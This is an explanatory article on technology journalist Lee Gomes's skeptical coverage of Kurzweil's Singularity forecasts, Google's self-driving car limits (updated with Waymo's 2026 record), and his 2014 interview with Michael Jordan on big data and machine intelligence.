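# Lee Gomes's Skeptical Journalism on the Singularity and Artificial Intelligence

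## Who Lee Gomes is and how he covered the Singularity

Lee Gomes is an American technology journalist known for skeptical reporting on artificial intelligence. In 2014 he wrote about the limits of Google's self-driving car and interviewed the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He also interviewed Yann LeCun, who was then running AI research at Facebook. Much of this work reports other people's opinions, so the doubts about predictions in his articles often come from the scientists he interviewed, and readers can only guess at his own view from his questions.

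Gomes came to the subject from newspapers. Cisco's *Lee Gomes*, a short profile on the company's news site, credits him with nearly two decades of writing about technology, much of it for the Wall Street Journal, where he was a columnist and a beat reporter covering some of the largest technology companies. The profile also lists the San Jose Mercury News and Forbes as employers. He had moved to Forbes by September 17, 2008, when Talking Biz News' *Hymowitz joins Forbes from WSJ* (2008) named him, as a "tech columnist", among the magazine's recent recruits from the Journal. His later articles on AI appeared in MIT Technology Review, Slate and IEEE Spectrum.

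### The terms

The Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described how this could happen. He reasoned that designing machines is itself a mental task, so a machine that beat people at every mental task could design a still better machine, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The novelist Vernor Vinge took the name from astrophysics, where a singularity is a point at which the ordinary rules of physics stop applying. According to Time magazine, he did so in the 1980s, and in 1993 he told a NASA symposium that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years.

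Human-level machine intelligence is a lower bar, meaning a machine that can do the range of mental work people do. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, and training on examples adjusts the strength of the connections between them. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. An AI winter is a period when funding and interest collapse because the field has failed to keep its promises.

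### Kurzweil's argument

The best-known predicted dates for the Singularity come from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor. In *The Singularity*, a piece for the website Edge, Kurzweil argued that most inventors fail because the market is not ready for their inventions, even though the inventions work. His concern with timing led him to build mathematical models of how technologies improve.

Kurzweil makes his main case for the Singularity in a long book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which starts from the price of computing. As a student in 1968, he watched one of his programs run on the most powerful computer in New England, an IBM machine that executed a million instructions a second and rented for $1,000 an hour. By the time the book came out, $1,000 bought a laptop that executed billions a second. Kurzweil holds that this improvement is exponential, meaning that computing power per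 dollar multiplies by a constant factor in each period, and that most people miss what is coming because they picture progress as linear. He calls the general pattern the law of accelerating returns.

The next step is to compare computers with the brain. If the brain does a finite amount of computing, exponential growth in computing power will reach that amount, and will soon do so at the price of a personal computer.

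Fast computers also need software, which Kurzweil expects researchers to develop by reverse-engineering the brain. They would scan it in ever finer detail, work out what each region does, and copy its methods. The book cites existing models of the cerebellum and of the regions that process sound as early progress. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he describes the job as covering hundreds of regions, each with its own methods, and says that work so far has "clearly demonstrated" that it is feasible. He does not think engineers must imitate every neuron, because the design of a brain region is simpler than the design of a neuron, as he writes in one of the book's headings.

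Together, these steps give human-level machines by 2029. After that the machines keep improving at the pace of computers while unaided brains stay as they are, and Kurzweil puts the Singularity in 2045. He expects a merger more than a takeover, and defines the event as people combining their brain power with computer power and thinking in ways they can "scarcely even contemplate today". This is looser than Vinge's idea. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, an otherwise routine summary of the book, complains that he defines the event more vaguely than earlier writers did. The complaint matters for anyone checking the forecast, because it is much harder to say in what year human life became "irreversibly transformed" than to say whether a machine can do a person's mental work in 2029.

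### What doubling does and does not show

The near dates follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose a $1,000 computer is weaker than the brain by some factor, and the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles at regular intervals. The number of doublings needed to match the brain is the base-2 logarithm of that factor. A computer a thousand times too weak needs ten doublings, which multiply its power by 1,024. Cory Doctorow, in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, a magazine interview with Kurzweil, uses the familiar eighteen months per doubling. The table compares that rate with one half as fast.

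| Shortfall | Doublings | Years, doubling every 18 months | Years, doubling every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand times | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| 1 million times | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| 1 billion times | 30 | 45 | 90 |

Linear growth is much slower. If a computer gained a fixed amount of power every eighteen months, equal to what it started with, it would take about 1,500 years to become a thousand times more powerful.

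The table also shows why it is hard to refute Kurzweil's dates by disputing his inputs. At the faster rate, underestimating the brain a thousandfold makes the predicted date only fifteen years too early. A critic can think Kurzweil has badly underestimated the brain and still arrive at a date within the lifetime of people now in school.

Ronald Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for Reason magazine, writes that Kurzweil predicted in September 2007 that within fifteen years a $1,000 laptop would have enough power to simulate the human brain. At the eighteen-month rate, computing power doubles ten times in fifteen years, so Kurzweil was in effect claiming that a 2007 laptop was about a thousand times too weak. If the doubling takes only a year, the implied gap is about 33,000 times. Whether the forecast came true in 2022 depends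 on how much computing one thinks the brain does, and serious estimates differ by several powers of ten.

The calculation assumes without proof both the size of the gap and that the doubling will continue. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, with progress that is slow at first, then fast, then flat. He expects a new technology to take over each time an old one flattens. In 2005 he thought three-dimensional molecular computing would succeed the flat silicon chip, with carbon nanotubes as the most promising candidate. Commercial chips are still silicon in 2026, which counts against his account of how the trend would survive, but the price of computing has kept falling, which supports his general claim.

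The premise about software is the weakest, because doubling has no bearing on it. A computer with the raw power of a brain still can't think without the right program. Kurzweil addressed this objection under the heading "The Criticism from Software", in a chapter that responds to fourteen criticisms. His answer relies on the brain as a working example that engineers can study and copy. His date for human-level machines therefore depends on progress in neuroscience, which has no price-performance curve as regular as the one for chips. Useful methods might also come from somewhere other than brain scans. The book includes neural networks as one of six items in a section on AI's toolkit, between Markov models and genetic algorithms.

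### The 2007 Summit and Gomes's columns

Kurzweil made his laptop forecast by video link to the second Singularity Summit, which met at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco on September 8 and 9, 2007. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, organized it. Tickets cost $50, a price the institute chose to draw a large audience, according to its announcement, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007). Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, counts about 1,000 people and more than 40 media outlets, while Bailey puts the attendance at about 600. Omohundro was a speaker and an adviser to the institute, so the lower figure may be safer.

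The speakers held different theories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the institute, sorted believers into schools. Followers of Vinge think the future beyond superhuman intelligence is unknowable. Followers of Good expect machines to improve themselves in a feedback loop. "Accelerationists" such as Kurzweil reason from trend lines. A person can hold one of these views without the others, so a skeptic's criticism of Kurzweil's trend lines does not refute Good's argument.

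Not everyone trying to build such machines was following Kurzweil's plan. Marcos Guillen's company, Artificial Development, was working on something similar, a simulation of the human cortex with 20 billion neurons. But Bailey got the impression that many of the builders had decided to raise an AI roughly as one raises a child. Sam Adams of IBM had led a project that aimed at the abilities of a three-year-old. Ben Goertzel wanted to release learning characters into the online world Second Life, where its users would teach them. Peter Voss, who ran Adaptive A.I., thought that AIs would almost certainly arrive in less than ten years and quite likely in less than five. They had not arrived by 2017, when the ten years ended.

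The most useful disagreement was between Kurzweil and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Norvig began with a forecast that was too conservative. In a 1986 novel set 1,500 years in the future, Arthur C. Clarke imagined an archive of a few billion pages that one person at a time could search, with a wait of tens of seconds. Twenty years after the novel appeared, Google was storing tens of billions of pages and answering tens of thousands of people in tenths of a second. This fits Kurzweil's point that people imagine progress as linear. But Norvig then observed that much of the world does not accelerate. Global economic output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 percent a year over the previous century, and average life expectancy showed no acceleration either.

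Kurzweil replied that his claims of acceleration are mainly about information technology, and that output figures miss how much better products have become. Bailey illustrates the second point by comparing a 1977 Apple II, which had 48 kilobytes of memory and cost $2,275, with a 2007 iMac that cost $1,149. That point is fair, since statisticians do struggle to price improvements in quality. But the first point weakens Kurzweil's case for the Singularity, which he describes as a transformation of human life as a whole. If only information technology is accelerating, he needs a further argument that its pace will carry over to medicine, factories and everything else. Bailey records no answer from him on life expectancy.

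Gomes may have written about the Summit in a Wall Street Journal column that month, possibly titled "The Singular Question of Human vs. Machine Has a Spiritual Side". No open copy of that column has surfaced, nor has any Forbes column by him on the Singularity from 2009 or 2010, so nobody can fairly credit him with a particular argument against Kurzweil in those years.

People were already asking whether the Singularity is a kind of faith. Doctorow opened his interview with Kurzweil by admitting that he could not tell whether it was a technical belief system or a spiritual one. Kurzweil addressed the comparison in his book, which has a section called "The Singularity as Transcendence" and another that answers "The Criticism from Theism". In the prologue, he describes a childhood in a Unitarian congregation that spent six months on each of the world's religions, and says that the religion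 he was really raised in was "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas". These religious associations are not evidence for or against his forecast for 2029, which should be tested by examining its premises.

Although Gomes had doubts, the business press was not especially hostile to Kurzweil. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*, the host introduces Kurzweil by noting that the Journal had called him a "restless genius" and Forbes had called him "the ultimate thinking machine". Gomes worked for both publications at one time or another.

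Technical people did object in print, sometimes moderately. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson grants that superintelligent machines and uploaded minds might exist a century from now. He thinks enthusiasts rate the chance too high, and that the prospect is no reason to neglect war, poverty, disease or climate change. He disagrees with them about probability and timing. Kurzweil would naturally answer with the doubling table, which makes a century look like a very long time, but Aaronson's doubt still holds to the extent that the table doesn't account for the obstacles.

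In June 2024 Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in which he again predicts human-level machines by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. As of December 2026, the first date is about three years away.

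## His 2014 reporting on the limits of Google's self-driving car

Gomes wrote three articles about Google's self-driving car in 2014, two for MIT Technology Review and one for Slate. Their claims are easier to check than forecasts of the Singularity because he named particular things the car could not do, and the project now carries paying passengers. The project became the company Waymo in 2016 and belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet.

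### What the experts expected

MIT Technology Review published the first article, *Urban Jungle a Tough Challenge for Google's Autonomous Cars*, on July 24, 2014. Two months earlier, Google had unveiled a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. A passenger in its earlier cars could take over when something went wrong, but Google had decided it couldn't count on people to stay focused on the road. Since passengers couldn't take over in the new prototype, the software would have to handle every situation the car encountered.

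Gomes contrasted Google's optimism with the views of academics at a conference on autonomous driving that month. Chris Urmson, the project's director, showed a video of a car driving through a real construction zone and stopping when a Google employee, posing as a construction worker, waved a hand-held stop sign. Alberto Broggi, a researcher at the University of Parma, thought understanding context was harder. A person waving his arms at the roadside may be a policeman trying to stop traffic, and a computer can detect the gesture without understanding what it means.

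The organizers asked the 500 experts attending how soon they would let a fully robotic car drive their children to school. Over half said 2030 or later, one in five said not until 2040, and about a tenth said never. Caution about their children's safety may have made these answers later than the same experts' estimates of when the cars would work. Several experts said they wouldn't be surprised if self-driving cars were limited for many decades to controlled places such as construction sites and campuses. Nissan, which had predicted in 2013 that it would sell self-driving cars by 2020, scaled that back at the conference to cars that could handle selected tasks, such as parking and freeway driving.

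John Leonard, an MIT expert on autonomous driving, complained that the public thought only legal and regulatory questions remained. He stood by an earlier prediction that he would not see a self-driving taxi in Manhattan in his lifetime.

### Prior maps and a list of failures

The second article, *Hidden Obstacles for Google's Self-Driving Cars*, published in MIT Technology Review on August 28, 2014, explained how much the car relied on a prior map, a detailed three-dimensional map of the road made in advance. To make one, a special vehicle fitted with sensors drove the route several times and scanned it. Computers and people then went through the data meter by meter to record the position of stationary objects such as traffic lights and curbs. Google loaded the map into the car before a trip. The car took the positions of these objects from the map, so its sensors and computer were free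 to track whatever was moving.

A Google executive had once written that the cars could "drive anywhere a car can legally drive". Gomes pointed out that this was true only where Google had already mapped the exact route, including driveways. He also published a list of things the car could not do, which Urmson had volunteered or confirmed:

- Google had not yet driven it in snow, and safety concerns ruled out tests in heavy rain.
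- It couldn't detect potholes, or an open manhole without cones around it.
- It would not obey a traffic light that had appeared overnight and was missing from the map, although it would slow or stop for traffic in its path.
- It detected pedestrians only as moving columns of pixels, so a police officer frantically waving for traffic to stop looked like anyone else.
- It couldn't tell a rock from a crumpled piece of paper and would try to drive around either.

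The car had improved at handling road crews, but Urmson said, "I could construct a construction zone that could befuddle the car."

The magazine's editors updated the article after Google clarified some points, but they did not specify the changes in their note. Because Google had a chance to correct the article's list, the list is better evidence than an outsider's guesses.

Urmson suggested that the problems on the list might be unsolved only because his engineers hadn't got to them yet. Academic researchers expected each remaining problem to be harder than the last, and Leonard wondered whether a car with the sensors of the time could ever make a left turn across fast oncoming traffic. Urmson wanted the car ready by the time his 11-year-old son turned 16, which would have been about 2019.

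### From missing abilities to missing intelligence

The Slate article, *Google self-driving car* (Gomes, 2014), appeared in October and took a much stronger position. *Another side to the driverless car discussion* (2014), a blog post, reprints long passages from it, including Gomes's analysis of Google's frequent claim that its cars had driven more than 700,000 miles safely. The cars had repeatedly driven the same few thousand mapped miles, mostly around the company's headquarters, while the United States has 4 million miles of public roads. Google had mapped roughly a tenth of one percent of the network and had covered each mapped mile a couple of hundred times on average. The record was therefore very weak evidence about how the cars would perform on other roads, though it was good evidence about familiar ones. Google also admitted to Gomes that its mapping process was too inefficient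 for the whole country.

Gomes pressed further on unmapped traffic lights. *Slate Magazine* (2014), another blog post, reproduces a passage in which Urmson conceded that the car could run a red light, but called an unmapped signal "very unlikely" because building one takes long enough for Google to add it to the map. Gomes then found a company that tows portable signals to roadworks and switches them on. Its marketing director described one in New Jersey that drivers could encounter on the way home even though it hadn't been there that morning. A Google spokesperson replied, "We will have to be ready for that."

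Leonard explained that such a small gap mattered because, although a single driver is very unlikely to meet a newly installed light, on any given day at least one driver somewhere very probably will. Suppose, for illustration, that each car has a one-in-a-million chance per day of meeting a new light. One car would wait about 2,700 years on average. Ten million cars would meet an average of 10 new lights a day, and a day with none would occur only about once in 22,000 days. New lights are also only one item on a list that Leonard considered practically endless.

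The article's central claim, which Gomes does not attribute to a source, is that the car would need a level of intelligence to handle everyday driving that machines would not have "for many years, if ever". Raj Rajkumar, who directed autonomous driving research at Carnegie Mellon, supported the "many years" part. He told Gomes that computers would not have this kind of reasoning "anytime soon", and that the Detroit carmakers he worked with regarded the early arrival of a fully self-driving car as "pure science fiction". Nothing Rajkumar said went as far as "if ever", though the July article had attributed a similar doubt to academics in general.

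The list of failures does not show that a self-driving car needs general intelligence. Snow, potholes and traffic lights are separate engineering problems that a team can solve one at a time. Gomes's conclusion depends on Leonard's point that the list is endless, so engineers can never finish it and only a machine that understands what it sees can handle the rest. But that follows only if the car has to handle every surprise alone. A car that can stop, ask a person for help or stay off difficult roads needs much less understanding.

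### Templeton's reply

Brad Templeton made roughly this objection soon afterwards in *Are today's challenges of making robocars dealbreakers?*, which went through the complaints one by one. He disclosed that he had consulted for Google's self-driving car team and said he was not speaking for it.

He thought prior maps were a strength, since any car will drive better with one than without. He also expected maps to get cheaper as software improved, because a car that can drive without a map can in effect make one. When a road changes, only the first car to arrive has to handle the change without an accurate map. It can stop safely, or a person can guide it, either from inside or from a remote office using pictures from its cameras, and the corrected map then goes to every other car. His rule for traffic lights was that a car does not go unless it can confirm the light is green. He thought slowing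 for a crumpled newspaper would be annoying, but people would tolerate it if it didn't happen often.

Templeton expected the first unsupervised cars to serve limited areas. They would be useful to anyone whose trip began and ended inside the area, and in places without snow they would not need to handle it. He also thought Google's car had to be safer than human drivers, not perfect, and that it could achieve this without being as fully aware of a situation as a person is.

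He answers that Leonard's arithmetic counts surprises but not the harm they do. Ten new traffic lights a day are a serious problem if cars run them and a minor one if cars stop. But this reply depends heavily on stopping being safe and on the car noticing that something has changed, a task Templeton called "fairly easy".

He was less fair when he said Gomes had wrongly thought Google was promising a complete product any day now. In the opening of the Slate article, which Governing's *Why the Autonomous Car Might Never Happen* reprints, Gomes cites Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who predicted in 2012 that self-driving cars would be ready in five years and still hoped in May 2014 to be proved right. Brin's forecast was a real promise from someone in charge, and Google did not keep it.

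Urmson soon began to predict a slower, more gradual rollout. In March 2016 Gomes covered his speech at the South by Southwest festival for *IEEE Spectrum* (2016). Urmson said that the cars might take as long as 30 years, and that early versions might work only in certain places and weather. People had read that the wait was three years or thirty, he said, and "it's a bit of both". He thus conceded much of what Gomes had reported about the car's limits, while accepting Templeton's view that a limited car was worth releasing. By 2019 Urmson had left Google to run another self-driving company, Aurora, and expected robotic cars in a handful of cities within five to ten years and everywhere in 30 to 50, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*.

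### Driverless cars in 2026

The first part of that forecast came true. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and served 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It was already giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in June (Popa, 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*). State data showed about 357,000 a week in California alone in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Through June, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, nearly 400 times the total that Gomes had questioned in 2014.

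Waymo's safety record also bears on several items from his list. The company compares its number of crashes with its estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. These are its figures for crashes with a reported injury.

| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
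| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

Running unfamiliar red lights or misjudging left turns would worsen a car's results in the first row, and driving into potholes, rocks and open manholes would worsen them in the last. The totals don't measure how the cars respond to a waving police officer. Overall, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark and 95 percent fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death. The second figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected under the benchmark.

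Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, and its human benchmark leaves out freeways. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group independent of Waymo, found that the cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). According to CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds*, the study used 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, which is almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

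Average drivers include drunk and sleepy ones, so comparing Waymo with professional drivers is a harder test. Researchers at Hunter College in New York claimed that Waymo was less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles, then retracted the report after Waymo pointed out errors. Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*, gives the corrected result as 62 percent fewer injury crashes and 87 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death. On city streets, Waymo has met Templeton's standard of driving more safely than people.

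Gomes's prediction failed if "everyday" driving includes taxi work in San Francisco. If it means driving anywhere, in any weather and without help, nobody has yet built the car he said was missing, and Waymo succeeded partly because it didn't need one.

Maps are the clearest example. *Another side to the driverless car discussion* questioned how Google's approach could work on a large scale unless the company largely eliminated its laborious mapping. Waymo has grown while keeping the maps. Its cars still travel only on roads it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and its entry into Munich will begin with manual mapping, according to WGY's *Waymo Robotaxis Heading To Munich, Germany* (2026). Service is still limited to set areas, but they keep expanding. In October, Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of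 robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

Waymo's remote staff also still help with the driving. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California between July and September in which they assisted a car, or about 4 for every 100 rides and one for every 200 miles. The rate per mile did not fall from the previous quarter. Waymo can run a business at that rate, but it is much too high to say that the cars drive without human help.

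Construction zones remain a weakness 12 years after Urmson said he could build one to confuse the car. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and suspended them in May 2026. It had recorded 13 construction-zone incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May, according to Curry (2026) in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. A software flaw could make a car enter a closed stretch of freeway and keep driving, S&P Global AutoTechInsight reports in *Waymo recalls 3,900 self-driving vehicles over software flaw in construction zones*. Freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on July 29, with other cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

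These incidents count against Templeton's confidence that a car would notice a changed road and stop. They also show a risk that Leonard's arithmetic omits. Ten million human drivers make different mistakes, but nearly 4,000 Waymo cars share any flaw in their software, and the company had to take all of them off the freeways. However, Waymo says its cars pass safely through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (SFist, 2026). At that rate, 13 failures in two months is about one in 47,000, though the failure rate on freeways alone must have been higher.

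Weather is a partly solved problem. Waymo's cars now drive in rain, but The Independent's *Why Waymo is pausing freeway rides across US* (2026) reports that the company recalled 3,800 of them in May because they could drive into flooded roads, and suspended service in Atlanta after one stopped in flood water. On snow, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes tens of thousands of miles of driving in places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It says validation is still under way and service will depend on local conditions. Denver opened to public riders on September 1, 2026, according to Prentzel's *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (2026), so its first winter with passengers is only beginning.

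Some parents have already gone further than most of the 500 experts expected to go themselves before 2030. In Phoenix and Nashville, children aged 13 to 17 can ride alone in Waymo's cars through an account linked to a parent's, and Waymo suggests using the service to get to school. This doesn't prove the experts wrong, because they were speaking only for themselves and may have been thinking of younger children.

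Leonard's forecast about Manhattan still stands, though not for the reason he had in mind. The city gave Waymo a six-month test permit in 2025, but by September 2026 New York had no driverless taxis, and the Tesla Cybercabs on its streets had a person in the driver's seat, as Khalifeh (2026) reports in *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City*. Popa blames politics: the mayor, the taxi lobby and labor unions oppose the service, and Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow it elsewhere in the state. Leonard had complained that people saw regulation as the only obstacle, but in Manhattan regulation now stops Waymo from showing whether its cars could do the job. He was 49 when he spoke to Gomes, so the forecast may not be settled for decades.

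## His 2014 interview with Michael Jordan on big data and general intelligence

In October 2014, the month his Slate article on the self-driving car appeared, Gomes published an interview that extended his doubts from the car to machine learning in general. He spoke on October 3 to Michael I. Jordan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the most respected researchers in the field. IEEE Spectrum ran the edited transcript as *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (2014). The questions and answers show that Gomes was often more pessimistic than Jordan.

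### Why large databases produce false patterns

In the 2010s, "big data" meant drawing conclusions from very large collections of records. Jordan explained its main danger to Gomes by describing a database as a table where each row is a person and each column is a fact about that person, such as age or income. An analyst who wants to predict heart attacks can test single columns or combinations of them, such as living in Beijing, cycling to work and holding a certain job. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of columns.

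If every column in a database holds a yes or a no, a pattern can require a yes, require a no, or ignore the column, so each new column triples the number of patterns. Fifteen columns give about 14 million patterns. With 168 columns, there are more patterns than atoms in the observable universe. Jordan also used this comparison, when talking about databases with millions of attributes for each person.

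With that many patterns to choose from, some will fit by luck. If a pattern randomly assigns a yes or a no to each of 20 people, some of whom have had heart attacks, it has a one-in-two chance of being right about each person and a one in 2^20 chance, or about one in a million, of being right about all of them. An analyst who tests only one pattern and gets a perfect match therefore has good reason to take it seriously, but one who tests 10 million random patterns should expect nine or ten meaningless perfect matches. Jordan compared this to billions of monkeys typing, one of which will write Shakespeare.

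Unlike coin tosses, real patterns overlap, and a long list of conditions may describe nobody, so the number of false matches varies between databases. Having data on more people also makes false matches much less likely. With 40 people instead of 20, the chance that any of the 10 million random patterns fits perfectly is about one in 110,000.

Jordan's warning was therefore that many conclusions will be false if hypotheses multiply faster than "the statistical strength of the data". He overstated it when he said that in any database he could find some combination of columns that predicts any outcome perfectly by chance, which isn't true of a table with many people and few columns. But analysts rarely insist on a perfect match, and a looser standard produces far more false positives. If predicting the outcome correctly for at least 18 of the 20 people is enough, 10 million random patterns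 produce about 2,000 false positives.

### Error bars and error rates

Jordan wanted analysts to include error bars, which show the range by which a prediction could plausibly be off. He said much of the machine-learning literature left them out. He also wanted analysts to control the familywise error rate, which is the chance of getting at least one false positive among all the hypotheses tested. If an analyst runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of getting at least one is 64 percent.

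The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the acceptable error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive among 10 million patterns below 5 percent, the analyst accepts a pattern only if luck would produce a match that good less than once in 200 million tries. A perfect match must cover at least 28 people to qualify, so the correction rejects all nine or ten of the false discoveries, which covered only 20. But such a strict rule also rejects real effects that are weak. Jordan said that researchers still had to make many of the better methods work on very large data sets, and that this would take decades.

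Jordan didn't mention a safeguard that takes less work, which is to test the surviving patterns on new people. A pattern that fitted the first 20 people by luck has only a one-in-a-million chance of fitting 20 more. Machine-learning researchers routinely hold back some of their data for this purpose. The test doesn't help if the new people differ from the old ones in some important way, but it weakens Jordan's claim that analysts who skip the full statistical work can't know which of their findings are useful.

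Error bars also don't show what causes what, as readers pointed out under a post about the interview that Bob, a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, had written. A pattern can be real without showing anyone what to change. Another reader answered that companies already dealt with this by running website experiments known as A/B tests.

### Where Gomes pressed and Jordan held back

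Gomes told Jordan there was "a certain fool's gold element to our current obsession" with big data. When Gomes brought up the medical insights that news stories promised, Jordan replied that nobody could be a complete skeptic or a complete optimist. He said that picking a few findings without error bars was "partial roulette" but still better than gambling without data.

Gomes also called the science of online advertising "incredibly primitive". He liked to look up silly Kickstarter projects and would then see ads from the same companies for months. Jordan thought how well it worked depended on the subject. He said Amazon recommended books and music very well because it had plenty of data about a limited field. Someone who buys a Taylor Swift song will probably want another, but someone who has just bought a refrigerator won't.

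Gomes and Jordan were closer in their views on machine vision. Gomes asked whether reports that computers now saw as well as people were even close to true. Jordan said deep learning was good at naming the object in a picture, and that face recognition was clearly solvable. But people can also take in a cluttered scene, see how its objects relate, and ask, "What if I sit down on that?" He considered those problems far from solved. When Gomes added that even face recognition seemed to need clean images, Jordan called this an engineering problem and said it would get better.

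Gomes and Jordan discussed Jordan's earlier statement that he would spend an unrestricted $1 billion grant on natural language processing, which means getting computers to handle ordinary language. One of his examples was the question "What's the second-biggest city in California that is not near a river?" To answer it, a program has to rank the cities by population, remove those near rivers and take the second one left. Rivers run through Los Angeles, San Diego and San Jose, the three largest, so the program also has to decide what counts as near. Jordan said Google's search engine handled the word "not" badly.

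Gomes asked whether a billion dollars would buy "the big enchilada of AI: machines that think like people". Jordan said he would start with a smaller problem, such as answering questions about geography. Gomes replied that it seemed "disappointing that even with a billion dollars" the result might work in only one domain. Jordan answered that such technologies usually developed this way. Vision researchers had begun with faces and speech researchers with single words, and both had then moved on to broader problems.

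Gomes then asked whether Jordan's opinion of a believer in the Singularity would "go up or down". Jordan said that luckily he never met such people. Gomes replied, "Oh, come on," and Jordan said that the Singularity was not an academic discipline. He saw it as partly philosophy about how society changes and partly literature, like science fiction, and he had never seen it produce an idea for an algorithm. Kurzweil's dates could still be right, since Jordan was judging whether the idea helps researchers.

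Gomes asked about the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it can't tell it from a human being. Jordan expected a "slow accumulation of capabilities" in speech, vision and language, probably with no single moment when a new intelligent entity appeared. He thought Google's systems already had a certain level of artificial intelligence. Gomes objected that they "would never be confused with being a human being" and asked whether Jordan was using "intelligent" to mean "useful". Jordan said yes. By that definition machine intelligence was already arriving, but Gomes was asking about something more like a human mind.

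### Jordan's protest

Jordan soon objected to the article in "Big Data, Hype, the Media and Other Provocative Words to Put in a Title", a post on the blog of AMPLab, a Berkeley research laboratory. The blog ma.tt (2014) noted that he disagreed with the title and with how the article characterized the interview. He asked readers to guess what the interview contained from the title and first paragraph, then read it and compare. He did not dispute the transcript. Gomes later quoted him as accepting that at least the heart of the piece was "actually me in my own words".

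Gomes answered in the comments under Bob's post. He had taped the conversation, typed and edited a transcript, and sent it to Jordan, who returned it with a few minor corrections. Jordan did not see the headline or the introduction before publication. Gomes had written the introduction, and an editor at the magazine had written the headline, which Gomes liked enough to congratulate the editor. He still thought the headline was "lively" and not exaggerated, but said that in hindsight he would gladly have shown Jordan both, since changing a word or two would have avoided the quarrel.

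The transcript makes it possible to check the introduction.

| Subject | Gomes's introduction | Jordan in the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Big data | Overeager adoption is "likely to result in catastrophes of analysis" | Careless analysts will "occasionally have some disastrously bad decisions" |
| Machine vision | "No further along" than physics when Newton sat under his apple tree | Deep learning "solves a certain class of problems", much as the falling apple taught people something about forces |
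| Brain-inspired chips | "A faith-based undertaking" | "Based, I believe, on faith" |

The line about chips is accurate. The line about big data presents disaster as likely, whereas Jordan described it as occasional, although he did compare careless analysis to building thousands of bridges without science. The line about vision is wrong because Jordan used the apple to describe a real advance that left most of the subject unexplained, and Gomes wrote as if there had been no advance.

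"Delusions" was not Jordan's word either, and he called the field "real" and "needed". Gomes defended the headline by listing six of Jordan's statements, four about brains, one about vision and one about error bars. The list supports the headline's criticism of brain-inspired chips much better than its criticism of big data. Gomes's best evidence on big data was Jordan's prediction of a "big-data winter", which Gomes mentioned only in closing. Gelman read both sides and thought they were saying much the same thing.

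### The winter that did not come

Jordan told Gomes that companies had promised too much. He predicted without hedging that within two to five years people would say that big data "came and went", and that researchers would then struggle for a time to get money for data analysis.

The five years ended in October 2019 without such a collapse. That same month Databricks, a data-analysis company founded by researchers from AMPLab, raised $400 million. The phrase "big data" did go out of fashion, so Jordan was partly right about the label, but investment continued and much of the excitement moved to deep learning.

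Jordan's warning about false positives has held up better. In a 2018 essay he described an ultrasound during his wife's pregnancy. A geneticist pointed to white spots near the heart of the fetus and said they raised the risk of Down syndrome to one in 20. Jordan traced the figure to a British study from about ten years earlier, which had used a machine with lower resolution, and concluded that the spots were probably noise that the newer machine could pick up. The geneticist told him that diagnoses had risen when the new machine arrived. The mistake came from applying old data to a new instrument, not from testing too many patterns, but it was the kind of careless inference he had warned about.

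### How general AI systems had become by late 2026

AI systems have since expanded beyond single domains. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model that designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black hole physics and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Chatbots now routinely answer questions like the one about California's rivers. According to DeepLearning.AI's news item *Behold Mythos!*, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, ranked first without outside tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects.

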